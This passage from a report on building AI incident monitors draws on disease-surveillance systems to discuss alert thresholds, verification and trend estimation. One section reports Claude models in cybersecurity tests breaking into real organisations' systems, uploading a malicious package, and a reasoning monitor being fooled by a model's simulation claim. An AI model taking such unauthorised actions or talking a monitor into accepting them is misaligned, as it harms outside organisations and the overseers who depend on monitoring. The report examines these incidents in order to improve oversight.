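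Counting articles by country also hides a disease's arrival in a new province, because articles about that province are added to the national total. In AI monitoring, the first report of a chatbot giving dangerous advice in a hospital could similarly be lost among hundreds of ordinary complaints about the same chatbot.

### When there are only one or two reports

Before running the methods, Collier set every daily count of one or two articles to zero. Isolated reports were often routine news about prevention or reassurances that a situation was under control, and removing them slightly improved the overall score. But a new outbreak may begin with only one or two articles, and GPHIN's first report on Wuhan cited two. BioCaster might have found more copies of the news, but if it had found only those two, this rule would have removed them. BioCaster also needed a disease name to start counting,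 and the disease did not have one yet. Collier concludes that counting alone is unlikely to catch the first few reports of an epidemic.

Anyone who tunes a system for average performance risks missing a pandemic. That would have been one miss among 287 postings, lowering the measured sensitivity by about a third of a percentage point. The person choosing the threshold would hardly notice the loss, and might accept it in return for fewer false alarms.

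A better rule weighs the harm from missing an incident against the time needed to check a report. If a report has probability p of being true, missing a true report would be as bad as losing L hours of work, and a check takes C hours, then checking is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. If a check takes one hour and missing a minor incident is as bad as losing ten hours, an analyst should check only reports with a better than 10% chance of being true. If missing a severe incident is as bad as losing 10,000 hours, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,000. Flags that are right 9% of the time fall just short of the threshold for minor incidents but far exceed the one for severe incidents. Nobody can estimate these harms precisely, but they differ so much that a single threshold for all of them makes little sense.

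An AI monitor could therefore send its analysts every report of a death or of an AI agent disabling a safety system, however weak the source, while requiring more evidence for reports of a chatbot quoting the wrong refund policy. The low threshold should apply only to what analysts see, because an unchecked rumour about a safety system is worth an hour of an analyst's time but seldom justifies an urgent call to a minister.

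Analysts also need a way to handle reports that are worrying but weak. *Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023) explains that WHO analysts can discard a potential signal, ask for verification, or keep watching it. They watch it for up to one or two weeks, depending on the hazard, and drop it if nothing more turns up. The time limit keeps the watch list from filling up with reports that nobody reads.

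Ranking reports is safer than deleting them. The EIOS newsletter describes a joint project of the WHO and the Robert Koch Institute to give articles a relevance score that analysts can use to filter their feed. An analyst with spare time could lower the cut-off and read more articles, which would be impossible if the software had deleted them.

### What recipients do with the alerts

It is harder to find out whether recipients read what they get. In a 2019 survey, GPHIN's subscribers reported high satisfaction with the Daily Report and said they read it regularly, but people who had stopped reading it were probably less likely to respond.

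*Evaluation of National Event-Based Surveillance, Nigeria, 2016–2018* reports that the national team collected 43,631 raw signals from September 2017 to June 2018 and passed 138 on for investigation. The team's logs show that follow-up began on 72 of the 138, but only four of those 72 appear in the records of the people who were supposed to investigate. Some investigators may have done the work without writing it down, since the team's logs list 63 signals as verified. But the team passed on only about three signals a week, so volume is an unlikely explanation for the missing records, and sending fewer alerts will not help if nobody has a routine for receiving them.

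At the Robert Koch Institute, only two of six officers agreed that the signals they found through EIOS led to public health action. The officers disagreed partly because only some of them counted telling the right people as an action.

The Canadian survey, the Nigerian logs and the German workshop don't show whether recipients pay less attention as the number of alerts grows. An AI incident monitor could measure this from the start by recording which alerts its recipients open and answer and comparing busy weeks with quiet ones.

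### Digests and interruptions

Items that can wait should go in a digest, so that only urgent ones interrupt the reader. Besides its digest, the Daily Report, GPHIN can send an Alert, an unscheduled email with a link to one article about a health event outside Canada. Alerts go to 982 subscribers in Canada and abroad. They don't meet the WHO's definition of an alert, which requires a verified and risk-assessed event that calls for intervention.

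GPHIN sent between 21 and 90 Alerts in most years of the decade before they nearly stopped in 2019, or fewer than two a week. In 2009 it sent 887, or about 17 a week, largely because of swine flu. By that autumn, most subscribers probably didn't need another email to know that swine flu was spreading.

Argus, the moderated system at Georgetown University, tried to be more selective during the same pandemic. Its analysts wrote about 22,000 reports on swine flu in a year, more than any user could read. *Event-based internet biosurveillance* (Nelson, Yang and colleagues, 2012) describes 15 criteria that senior staff set for emailing a report to users. Some concerned severity, such as deaths in people with no underlying illness, and others concerned novelty, such as a mutation of the virus. Even so, Argus generated 1,580 alerts in six months, or about 60 a week.

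The staff tightened the criteria as users gave feedback and the pandemic became familiar. At first a single infected health worker, soldier or official was enough for an alert. By November 2009 such cases were so common in the news that only a cluster qualified. Staff also stopped sending alerts for a shortage of ventilators alone, and sent them only when a whole hospital or clinic system was under strain.

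Nelson and colleagues also compared the weekly number of alerts in each category with the WHO's case counts over about four months. The 56 alerts about large increases in cases had a correlation of 0.80 with the official counts, where 1 would be a perfect match. Combining the five categories that matched the counts best raised the correlation only to 0.81 and required 502 alerts. The remaining 634 alerts matched the counts weakly or not at all. A user who wanted only to follow the size of the pandemic could have read just the 56 alerts about large increases.

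The other categories can still be useful. The 84 alerts about failing antiviral drugs or unusual treatments had almost no correlation with case counts, but a doctor might have changed a prescription because of one. A category should be judged by whether recipients would act differently after reading its alerts.

An AI monitor could also raise its threshold for alerts as a harm becomes familiar. The first court filing with citations invented by a chatbot deserved an alert to court administrators, but the hundredth belongs in a digest unless something about it is new, such as a judge relying on the invented case in a ruling. Severity rules should use facts that an editor can check, such as a death, a hospital admission or a product recall. MIT's two expert reviewers rated severity on a scale, and they agreed too little for such a score to decide who gets an email alert.

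### One story, one alert

Copied stories can turn one minor item into an apparent surge. In August 2008, BioCaster produced alarms about yellow fever in Brazil after reports from the Canadian Press, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health website and another monitoring system. Many of these reports traced back to one notice in which Brazil's health ministry repeated its vaccination advice for travellers. BioCaster recognised duplicates only by their web address and the first 20 characters of the title, so it counted the same notice several times.

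A monitor that traces entries to their original source, as proposed in the previous section, can treat reports from the same source as one story and send at most one alert. The recipient should get another alert only when new facts might affect a decision, such as a second victim, a new country or a statement from the developer that it has withdrawn the product.

### A budget for each recipient

Even well-chosen rules can produce too many emails. An alert budget limits how often each recipient is interrupted in a given period. The limit should differ between audiences because their needs differ. South Korea's agency put 51 of the 96 events it shared externally into weekly public reports, 37 into online travel advice and eight into a monthly newsletter for health workers. A doctor who read only the newsletter saw eight items in five months, presumably the ones most likely to matter in a clinic.

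Suppose an AI monitor adds 70 entries a week, about the lower of the OECD's estimates for its own monitor. A transport regulator agrees to two interruptions a week and a ten-item digest on Fridays. The monitor's editors select the entries about vehicles, rank them by severity and novelty, and send the top two immediately if they are serious enough, so the regulator might get no interruptions in a quiet week. The next ten go into the digest, and the rest stay in the searchable database.

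A strict limit could hold back an alert about the third severe crash in a week. The editors and the regulator should agree on some events, such as a crash that kills several people, that always trigger an immediate alert. If these exceptions use up the limit most weeks, either the list of exceptions is too long or the regulator needs more staff.

### Keeping a record of what was left out

Every threshold and budget excludes some reports, and the monitor's staff can find their mistakes only if they keep those reports. The log should give each one's date and score, the rule that excluded it and the version of the software. In Nigeria, only 66 of the 138 signals passed on for investigation had a record showing that staff had prioritised them first. A reviewer could not reconstruct why the other 72 had gone forward when tens of thousands of signals had not.

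A log also lets staff compare their decisions with another organization's. Kim and colleagues found five events on the WHO's list that the Korean agency had not classed as events. They suggest this is because national and international priorities differ, which may well be right, since an outbreak can matter to the WHO without threatening South Korea. A written reason for each decision would let the agency tell deliberate exclusions from oversights.

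An analyst can estimate roughly how many events the monitor misses by reading a random sample of the excluded reports, but will rarely find a particular missed event that way. In the invented example of 3,500 articles, the 95% program leaves 3,308 unflagged, including two real events. An analyst who reads 100 of them has about a 6% chance of finding at least one of the two. Over 250 working days, the analyst would find about 15 of the 500 missed events, enough for a rough estimate of the total. To catch missed events in time to act, the analyst would do better to read the reports that scored just below the threshold, along with any that mention a death or another severe harm.

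## Verifying a report before acting on it

After an analyst picks a report out of the day's news, someone has to check whether it is true. A false rumour of plague can damage a country's trade and tourism, and people can die if nobody follows up a true one. The WHO set up a team to check such rumours in early 1997. *Rumors of disease in the global village* (Grein, Kamara and colleagues, 2000) describes how the team worked and what it found in its first two years.

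### How the WHO checks a rumour

The team first judged whether an outbreak would matter beyond the country, based on how severe the illness was, whether it might cross borders or disrupt travel and trade, and whether the country was likely to need help. If the outbreak seemed important enough, the team looked up how common the disease normally was there and emailed the details to the WHO's regional office. Staff there asked the national health authorities for confirmation, usually through the WHO's representative in the country. The team could also ask aid organisations working in the area, such as the Red Cross and Médecins Sans Frontières. It then decided whether there were more cases than expected for that place and time, which is the definition of an outbreak.

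From July 1997 to July 1999 the team followed up 315 reports. It put 246 of them on a weekly list for health officials and later could not substantiate two of those. Of the 69 it left off, 58 weren't outbreaks or didn't matter internationally, four could not be substantiated, including two reports of smallpox, and seven inquiries were inconclusive. So six of the 315 reports, or about 2%, were unfounded as far as anyone could tell, even though most of the first reports came from unofficial sources such as the news media.

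The team received many more reports than it followed up, and it had already discarded the ones that looked unimportant, so the 98% figure doesn't mean that 98% of outbreak rumours are true. During the 2004 outbreak of bird flu, the WHO's office for the Western Pacific identified 40 rumours and verified only nine as true, according to Samaan, Patel and colleagues in *Rumor surveillance and avian influenza H5N1*. People probably report a lot of dead chickens when they are worried about bird flu. Neither figure can be assumed to hold for AI incidents, so an AI monitoring team will have to measure its own.

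The team verified most reports within a few days, and important ones usually in less than 48 hours. The median time from the first report to the weekly list was three days, though one case took 69. It took longer for the WHO to hear of an outbreak in the first place, with a median of 18 days where the start was known.

### Why governments answer, and why they delay

In the 1990s the WHO depended on governments' goodwill for answers to its questions about possible outbreaks. Article 10 of the revised International Health Regulations now requires a government to acknowledge a verification request and send whatever public health information it has about the event within 24 hours. If the government refuses to work with the WHO on an event that poses a large enough risk, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries. The Regulations set no fine for a late answer. The WHO asked China about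 the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 1 January 2020 and did not receive official information until 3 January.

A government that confirms an outbreak may get medical help, but other countries may also stop buying its meat or sending it tourists. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) treats the decision to disclose as a problem in game theory, because it depends on a country's self-interest. The model includes sanctions that other countries impose out of fear, before anyone has confirmed an outbreak. Although these sanctions look unfair, a government that expects them even if it stays quiet has less to gain by doing so.

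Governments also delay without meaning to. About half the outbreaks on the WHO's list were in countries going through wars or similar emergencies, where a health ministry may have nobody to send. It is also hard to tell whether 40 cases of cholera are an outbreak if nobody knows how many the district has in a normal year. The WHO therefore offered help whenever it opened an inquiry, such as transporting samples to a laboratory or sending a field team. This gave governments both the means to answer and a reason to do so.

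ProMED, the email list for disease reports, has no legal power over governments and relies instead on the expertise of its moderators, who specialize in human, animal or plant disease. They judge whether a report is plausible, name its source and add their own comments before sending it out. If they can't confirm a report that seems important, they can label it a "request for information" to show that it is unconfirmed and ask readers for help checking it. ProMED's first post about Wuhan, sent to thousands of readers on 30 December 2019, was one of these requests.

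### What editors of AI incidents can't settle

An AI monitor can copy ProMED's labels and hire specialists, but it has nothing like Article 10, so a company can ignore an email from the AI Incident Database.

Even a cooperative company could not answer every question. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm began to influence decisions, or when the harm ended, since some families lost their children to foster care. An editor could confirm that the algorithm existed and discriminated, and still not know whether it was the reason a particular family was accused.

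When a news story combines several events, an editor who confirms one has not confirmed the others. If a recommendation algorithm harms society gradually, the editor may have no individual victim to interview.

Paeth and colleagues regard some uncertainty as unavoidable and recommend recording it. One of the classification schemes used with their database separates what is known about the cause of a failure from what an expert considers likely or possible. By the time of their paper, analysts had applied it to 188 of the database's more than 750 incidents. The same idea works for verification. A typical report of an AI harm makes at least three claims: that something happened, that a particular AI system was involved, and that the system caused the harm. Each claim needs its own status, because an editor may confirm the first in a day and never confirm the last.

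### What Anthropic found in its own records

Sometimes only the developer knows there is anything to verify. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, after their instructions told them they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day, notified its testing partner and the organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July.

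The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed the intrusions. Outsiders did see one trace, a malicious package that a model had uploaded to a public software repository and that the repository's security system removed. But a malicious package doesn't show that an AI model wrote it during a test. A news-based monitor could not have found these incidents before the announcement, and afterwards every newspaper story about them came from one source.

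In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that corrected both the number of incidents and the explanation. Staff gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found transcripts that the first search overlooked, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity, which is reassuring but not conclusive. In a separate test, a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

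The change in Anthropic's explanation matters more for verification. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the models had acted on a reasonable mistake about where they were. It based this on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly. It also regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

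Anthropic reached the new view partly by experiment. Researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, from points within the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The reruns also weakened a hopeful finding from July. An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, which Anthropic had cited as a reason for cautious optimism. But even a complete transcript records only one run, and in most of the reruns the same model continued its attack.

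Investigators can restart an AI incident partway through with one fact changed, which they can't do with an epidemic, so in this respect AI incidents are easier to investigate than outbreaks. Restarting one requires the transcript and the exact version of the model, and Anthropic had both in this case. It has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

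A government tester can provide a separate source. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests. This was a different incident, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, but it still supports the claim that the model sometimes takes unauthorised actions. That claim no longer depends on Anthropic's records alone.

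### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access like an employee's and would publish its results. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further terms from Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

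| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk staff | A handful of models and selected tests and records, for six weeks | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope |
| What may stay secret | Information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Confidential information, and anything staff say that OpenAI won't attest to and Apollo can't establish independently |
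| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how the limits affected its conclusions | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |

These terms improve on earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication. Anthropic could likewise have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it removed nothing.

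But a better right to publish doesn't always mean readers see more evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about the speed of research, not incidents, drew on much more confidential material. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of what that evidence means.

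OpenAI's rule about internal models could hide whole incidents. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved a model it used only for research. If Transluce found a similar case at OpenAI during its pilot, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised. Other safety researchers made the same complaint to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should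 see or how they should report it.

For an incident monitor, the evaluators are useful but limited. An editor can send METR a tip about Claude, but METR doesn't have to look into it, and none of the published terms guarantee the editor an answer by a deadline. Also, most AI incidents involve companies that have no such evaluators, such as a hospital software vendor or a bank that has built its own chatbot.

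### A verification ladder

A monitor that cannot compel answers can still match its response to the evidence it has. In the ladder below, a report is a signal until documents or logs support it, and an event after that.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What the monitor may do |
|---|---|---|
| **Single report** | Somebody alleges a harm | Log it as unverified and ask questions. If the harm is severe, privately notify the company and the responsible authority |
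| **Independent second source** | The allegation doesn't rest on one person's word | Send a provisional alert to people who can check further or take a cheap precaution |
| **Documents or logs** | What the system did in this case | Record an event, count it and name the product |
| **Reproduction** | The system can do it again | Warn other users and press for a fix or a temporary shutdown |
| **Official finding** | What a court or regulator has concluded about cause and responsibility | State the conclusion as that body's finding and add the event to the reference record |

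Evidence won't always arrive in this order. A tester may reproduce a dangerous answer before anyone finds the original conversation. The reproduced answer justifies a warning about the product, but it doesn't prove that the product gave that answer to the person in the news story.

The source of the evidence also matters. A company that publishes logs of its own failure is usually credible about the failure, because it has little reason to invent one, but its explanation deserves more doubt. Anthropic's July account of the three break-ins has held up, while the more flattering explanation of why they happened held up for about six weeks.

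Take an invented case that begins with a story in a local newspaper.

| Day | New evidence | Level reached | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A woman tells the newspaper that a pharmacy chain's chatbot told her father to double his dose of a blood thinner. He is in hospital with internal bleeding | Single report | Logs the story as unverified, asks her for the conversation, and privately notifies the chain and the medicines regulator |
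| 2 | Three national websites repeat the story | Single report | No change, since all three rely on the local newspaper |
| 4 | A pharmacist in another town describes a customer who got similar advice from the chatbot | Second source | Sends a provisional alert to other pharmacies that use the same chatbot |
| 7 | The daughter shares a link to the conversation. The chatbot had told her father to take a missed dose together with the next one | Documents or logs | Records an event, corrects the description and sends the correction to everyone who got the alert |
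| 10 | A university researcher asks the chatbot the same question 150 times and gets the dangerous answer six times | Reproduction | Publishes a warning and urges the chain to switch off answers about doses |
| 200 | The regulator finds that the advice contributed to the bleeding, together with a second medicine that the chatbot hadn't asked about | Official finding | Adds the finding about the cause to the entry |

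The claims in this case reach different levels of verification at different times. By day 7 the monitor has confirmed what the chatbot wrote, but it has only the daughter's word that the advice caused the bleeding. Until day 200, the entry should therefore describe the advice as established and its role in the bleeding as alleged.

The researcher was right to ask 150 times. If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer 4% of the time, 20 attempts have a 44% chance of producing only safe answers (0.96^20), so a monitor that stopped there might wrongly dismiss the story. The chain might also have changed the chatbot after the call on day 1, in which case even 150 safe answers would tell the monitor little about the version the father used. The monitor should still call on day 1, because other customers may be in danger, and should ask the chain to preserve its logs and the old version.

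### Does checking come too late?

An obvious objection to waiting for proof is that it delays the warning. By the time a regulator has reached a finding, the chatbot may have given the same advice to thousands of people. Some critics of the WHO's system thought it should pass on every report and let readers judge for themselves, and others thought the public heard about outbreaks too late.

The WHO published outbreak reports in two places. The weekly list went to about 800 subscribers, mostly in health agencies and aid organisations, and included outbreaks that the team was still checking. The public website carried only officially confirmed outbreaks. Grein and colleagues defend this filtering by arguing that most health workers lack the time and contacts to sort through rumours themselves. Their evidence suggests that sharing early did little damage, since only two of 246 reports were unfounded.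 Checking took days, while the outbreaks had often already gone unreported for weeks.

A confidential list of unconfirmed reports works less well for AI incidents than for outbreaks. Health officials can act on an unconfirmed outbreak on the public's behalf, for example by checking their stocks of vaccine. With a consumer chatbot, the users may be the only people who can take the precaution, and they don't see the list. A monitor should therefore be more willing to publish a provisional warning when the precaution takes users almost no effort, such as asking a pharmacist before changing a dose. It should require stronger evidence before asking a hospital to switch off software that patients depend on.

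Provisional warnings need corrections, which often reach fewer people than the original warning. A newspaper that copied the first version may drop the word "unverified" and never print the update. The monitor can at least put "unverified" in the title, send each correction to everyone who received the alert, and keep the old wording visible in the entry's history. It also needs a date for reviewing each open case and a status for cases that nobody can resolve, like the seven on which the WHO's team never reached a conclusion. Otherwise an accusation against a company could stay marked "under investigation" for years after investigation has stopped.

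A first warning will also need less correcting if it leaves out untested explanations. Anthropic could have told the public in July that its models had entered three organisations' systems and that it did not yet know why.

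## Judging from incident reports whether a risk is growing

Many readers will take a rising count of verified incidents to mean a growing risk. Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) tested a similar assumption about disease news in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*, examining whether the number of reports about influenza could show when an epidemic had begun.

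### Influenza in 24 countries

The researchers took weekly counts of influenza reports from HealthMap (January 2013 to July 2019) and from the WHO's platform EIOS (November 2017 to December 2019). Their reference record was FluNet, a WHO database of laboratory-confirmed cases. They applied the same statistical method to the reports and the confirmed cases to find the weeks when the average level shifted, then compared the dates.

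The report counts revealed 175 of 238 epidemics (73.5%) at some point, but only 22 (9.2%) within two weeks before or after the start. The 238 seems to include some epidemics twice, once for each system. HealthMap detected no epidemics within that window in 12 of the countries, and EIOS detected none in 19. In 15 countries, EIOS's signal typically came more than halfway through the epidemic.

Performance varied a lot between countries. HealthMap found every epidemic in the United States but only 55% of those in India, where influenza has no clear season. Its sensitivity was higher in countries that scored better on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. When the index is put on a 100-point scale, each additional ten points was associated with about 17 percentage points more sensitivity. HealthMap also tended to detect epidemics earlier where it collected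 more reports, and EIOS did better further from the equator. These estimates are rough because they cover only 24 countries. In one of them, a freer press was associated with lower sensitivity, though that could be chance.

These systems were not built to find seasonal influenza. Journalists have little reason to announce an illness that comes every winter, and stories about colds use many of the same words. Analysts also read the reports rather than just waiting for their number to rise. Ganser and colleagues accept these points and expect the systems to do better with a disease like Ebola.

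That reply supports using the systems to discover unusual outbreaks, but not using the news to judge whether a familiar harm is growing. AI-generated scams and court filings with invented citations are now more like influenza than Ebola, because they are common and each new case is less newsworthy than the last.

### What goes into a count

Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues both start from the problem that a count of reports mixes three quantities:

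reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that reach the monitor

An invented example of a medical chatbot shows how far the count can drift from the danger.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harms per million conversations | 50 | 30 | × 0.6 |
| Harms | 500 | 900 | × 1.8 |
| Share that reach the monitor | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
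| Reports | 10 | 36 | × 3.6 |

Reports have more than tripled and harms have nearly doubled, but harms per conversation have fallen. A hospital planning for patients needs the number of harms, while a regulator deciding whether the company's fixes are working needs the harms per conversation. The monitor has only the number of reports, shown in the bottom row.

Late reports distort the count further, because recent months look quieter than they will once all the reports are in. Abraham and colleagues correct for this with nowcasting, which estimates how many incidents have happened but not yet reached the database. If 40% of a month's incidents normally arrive within a month, and eight have arrived so far, the estimated total is 8 / 0.4 = 20. The correction assumes that delays stay the same, so it will overestimate if editors start to work faster. It also magnifies chance variation. If only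 a fifth of the incidents normally arrive in time, each extra report adds five incidents to the estimate, which is the largest correction the researchers allow.

Mengesha and colleagues' software simply ignores the latest three months of data. Three months is probably long enough for deepfakes, since about 98% of the deepfake incidents since 2021 that reached the AI Incident Database did so within four months. It is too short for self-driving incidents, which took an average of 170 days to get there.

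The choice of date can also reverse the apparent trend. In one of Abraham and colleagues' models, self-driving incidents were falling when counted by the date of the report but rising when counted by the date they happened.

### Self-driving cars in the news and in official records

Self-driving cars are among the few AI products for which researchers can compare the news with a compulsory record. California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions and miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly number of collisions with the number of self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database.

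The two series were barely correlated (0.12). Shifting one by up to six months, in case the news was late, raised the correlation to 0.20 at most, which could still be chance.

The records differed most visibly after October 2023, when one of Cruise's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian and the company suspended its service. In California's record, Cruise's collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the next six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of media coverage. The rise was small enough that it could have been chance, but someone following only the news would have seen no sign that the suspension had worked.

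Abraham and colleagues then tested whether the two records would at least lead to the same broad judgement. They divided the course of an AI harm into six phases, modelled on those of an epidemic.

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which doesn't prove that none happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and the rate is very low |
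| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use of the system |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are few and mild because controls work |

The phases are meant to help a government use its staff well. It might only monitor a rare harm, but immediately investigate one that is expanding rapidly or is endemic and unmitigated. The researchers assign a phase based on how far a month's figure is from the average and whether the figures have risen over three months.

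The two records produced the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some of that agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa is a measure that removes it. Two people who each write "rain" at random on 90% of days will agree 82% of the time without knowing anything about the weather. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.06

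With a kappa this close to zero, the news record gave almost no information about the phase in the official one.

Part of this failure comes from how few self-driving incidents the database has. It had none in 46 of the 85 months compared, so those months counted as "no evidenced occurrence". California's record never had that phase, so the two could not agree in any of those months. They agreed in 13 of the other 39. Leaving out the empty months would raise kappa to roughly 0.15, which is still poor. The database averaged 0.6 incidents a month, so even a month with one incident was above average, and neither of the "rare" phases ever appeared.

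### How fair was the comparison?

The two records also cover different things. *Reporting Collisions*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, required companies to report any collision that caused property damage, injury or death, even a scraped bumper. The rule applied only to cars driving under a testing permit. The AI Incident Database includes incidents from outside California, and some that involve Teslas with a human driver in charge. A database that recorded every serious crash and no minor ones might also have scored badly in this test. A fairer test would compare the news with only those collisions that injured someone.

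Abraham and colleagues also say that the records overlap for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period is 74 months. The agreement between the records would probably still be weak after correcting for the 11-month difference, but nobody can reproduce the figures without knowing which months were used.

The reporting rules behind official records can also change. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has new requirements for driverless testing in 2026. For collisions, companies must now file a five-day report, updates and a monthly report. They must also file separate reports on braking events and miles driven. Anyone comparing 2026 with earlier years will have to check whether companies are still counting the same kinds of collisions.

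Abraham and colleagues argue that an expert can find in the news what statistical methods miss. They read the incident reports, excluding those that involved Teslas or came from outside California, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. But they already knew the industry's history and had California's official record to consult. Even so, their dates didn't match the shifts that their statistical method found in that record, the nearest of which were in December 2021 and August 2023.

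The researchers also assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so they attribute changes in the number of incidents to changes in how much the cars are driven. This method can show when more cars came onto the road but, as the researchers acknowledge, not whether the cars became more dangerous.

### Dividing by miles driven

California's mileage figures cover December 2020 to November 2024. In that time the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents and the cars drove 23.4 million miles, which gives about 1.7 incidents per million miles. The rate fell slightly, but a trend that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time if nothing had changed. The incidents also came from several states, while the mileage covers only California. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater danger, which is plausible, but these figures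 cannot establish it.

Mengesha and colleagues had better data for the whole country. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, recorded 537 crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers used an industry association's reports and Waymo's announcements to estimate that self-driving cars covered about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.5.

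Both the number of reports and the mileage in that calculation are uncertain. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash, and that the number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric". It also notes that some companies report faster and more fully because their vehicles transmit crash data automatically. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage, and the 2025 figure is partly an extrapolation.

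The conclusion allows for some error in the mileage estimate, though. With 1.9 times as many crashes, the rate fell as long as the cars drove more than about 108 million miles in 2025, and the estimate is far above that. The crash and mileage figures also come from different sources, so the fall in the rate does not result from how the researchers calculated it.

### Deepfakes without a good measure of exposure

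Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make or see, so for their second case Abraham and colleagues used stars, which programmers give to projects they like on the code-sharing site GitHub. They added up the stars of eight popular tools for faking faces and voices, halving each star's weight every two years. This is a weak proxy because someone who stars a project may never use it, a fraud gang can make thousands of videos with one copy, and people who use commercial apps aren't counted.

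The researchers had 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They built a model that predicts the number of incidents each month from the stars, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth curve over time. They called the amount by which the actual number was above or below the prediction the excess risk. It shifted upwards in March 2022, and its average over the next 43 months was above the earlier level. They conclude that deepfakes are endemic and unmitigated.

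The model includes its own curve over time, so a positive excess risk means only that there were more incidents than the curve and the other factors predicted. It does not measure the rate of harm per use.

The timing is uncertain too. The paper links the March 2022 shift to the release of two tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but its appendix describes Roop as triggering a viral explosion in 2023. In a robustness check that used the same two-year half-life, the main shift moved to September 2021.

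The phase also depends on the analyst's choices. Deepfakes since March 2022 are "endemic unmitigated" in a simplified three-phase scheme and "endemic mitigated" in the original six-phase scheme. When the researchers divided the series more finely, February to September 2025 became "rare mitigated", although it had 13.2 incidents a month, the most in the record. This happened because the number of stars, the denominator, had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk really returned to normal or the denominator simply outgrew the numerator. A government would respond very differently to a harm that is rare and under control than to one that is endemic and unchecked.

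The researchers also used the same data to credit a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a large, statistically significant fall in risk. But the database then averaged about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so there was probably only about one incident in the three months before the policy and one in the three months after. Their forecasts for the following year ranged from 2.6 to 16.4 incidents a month, depending on the model.

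Deepfake incidents in the database rose from fewer than one every three months before March 2022 to 6.5 a month afterwards, far more than chance could explain. We don't know how much of the increase came from more deepfakes, more harm per deepfake, or more attentive journalists and editors.

### The chatbot estimate

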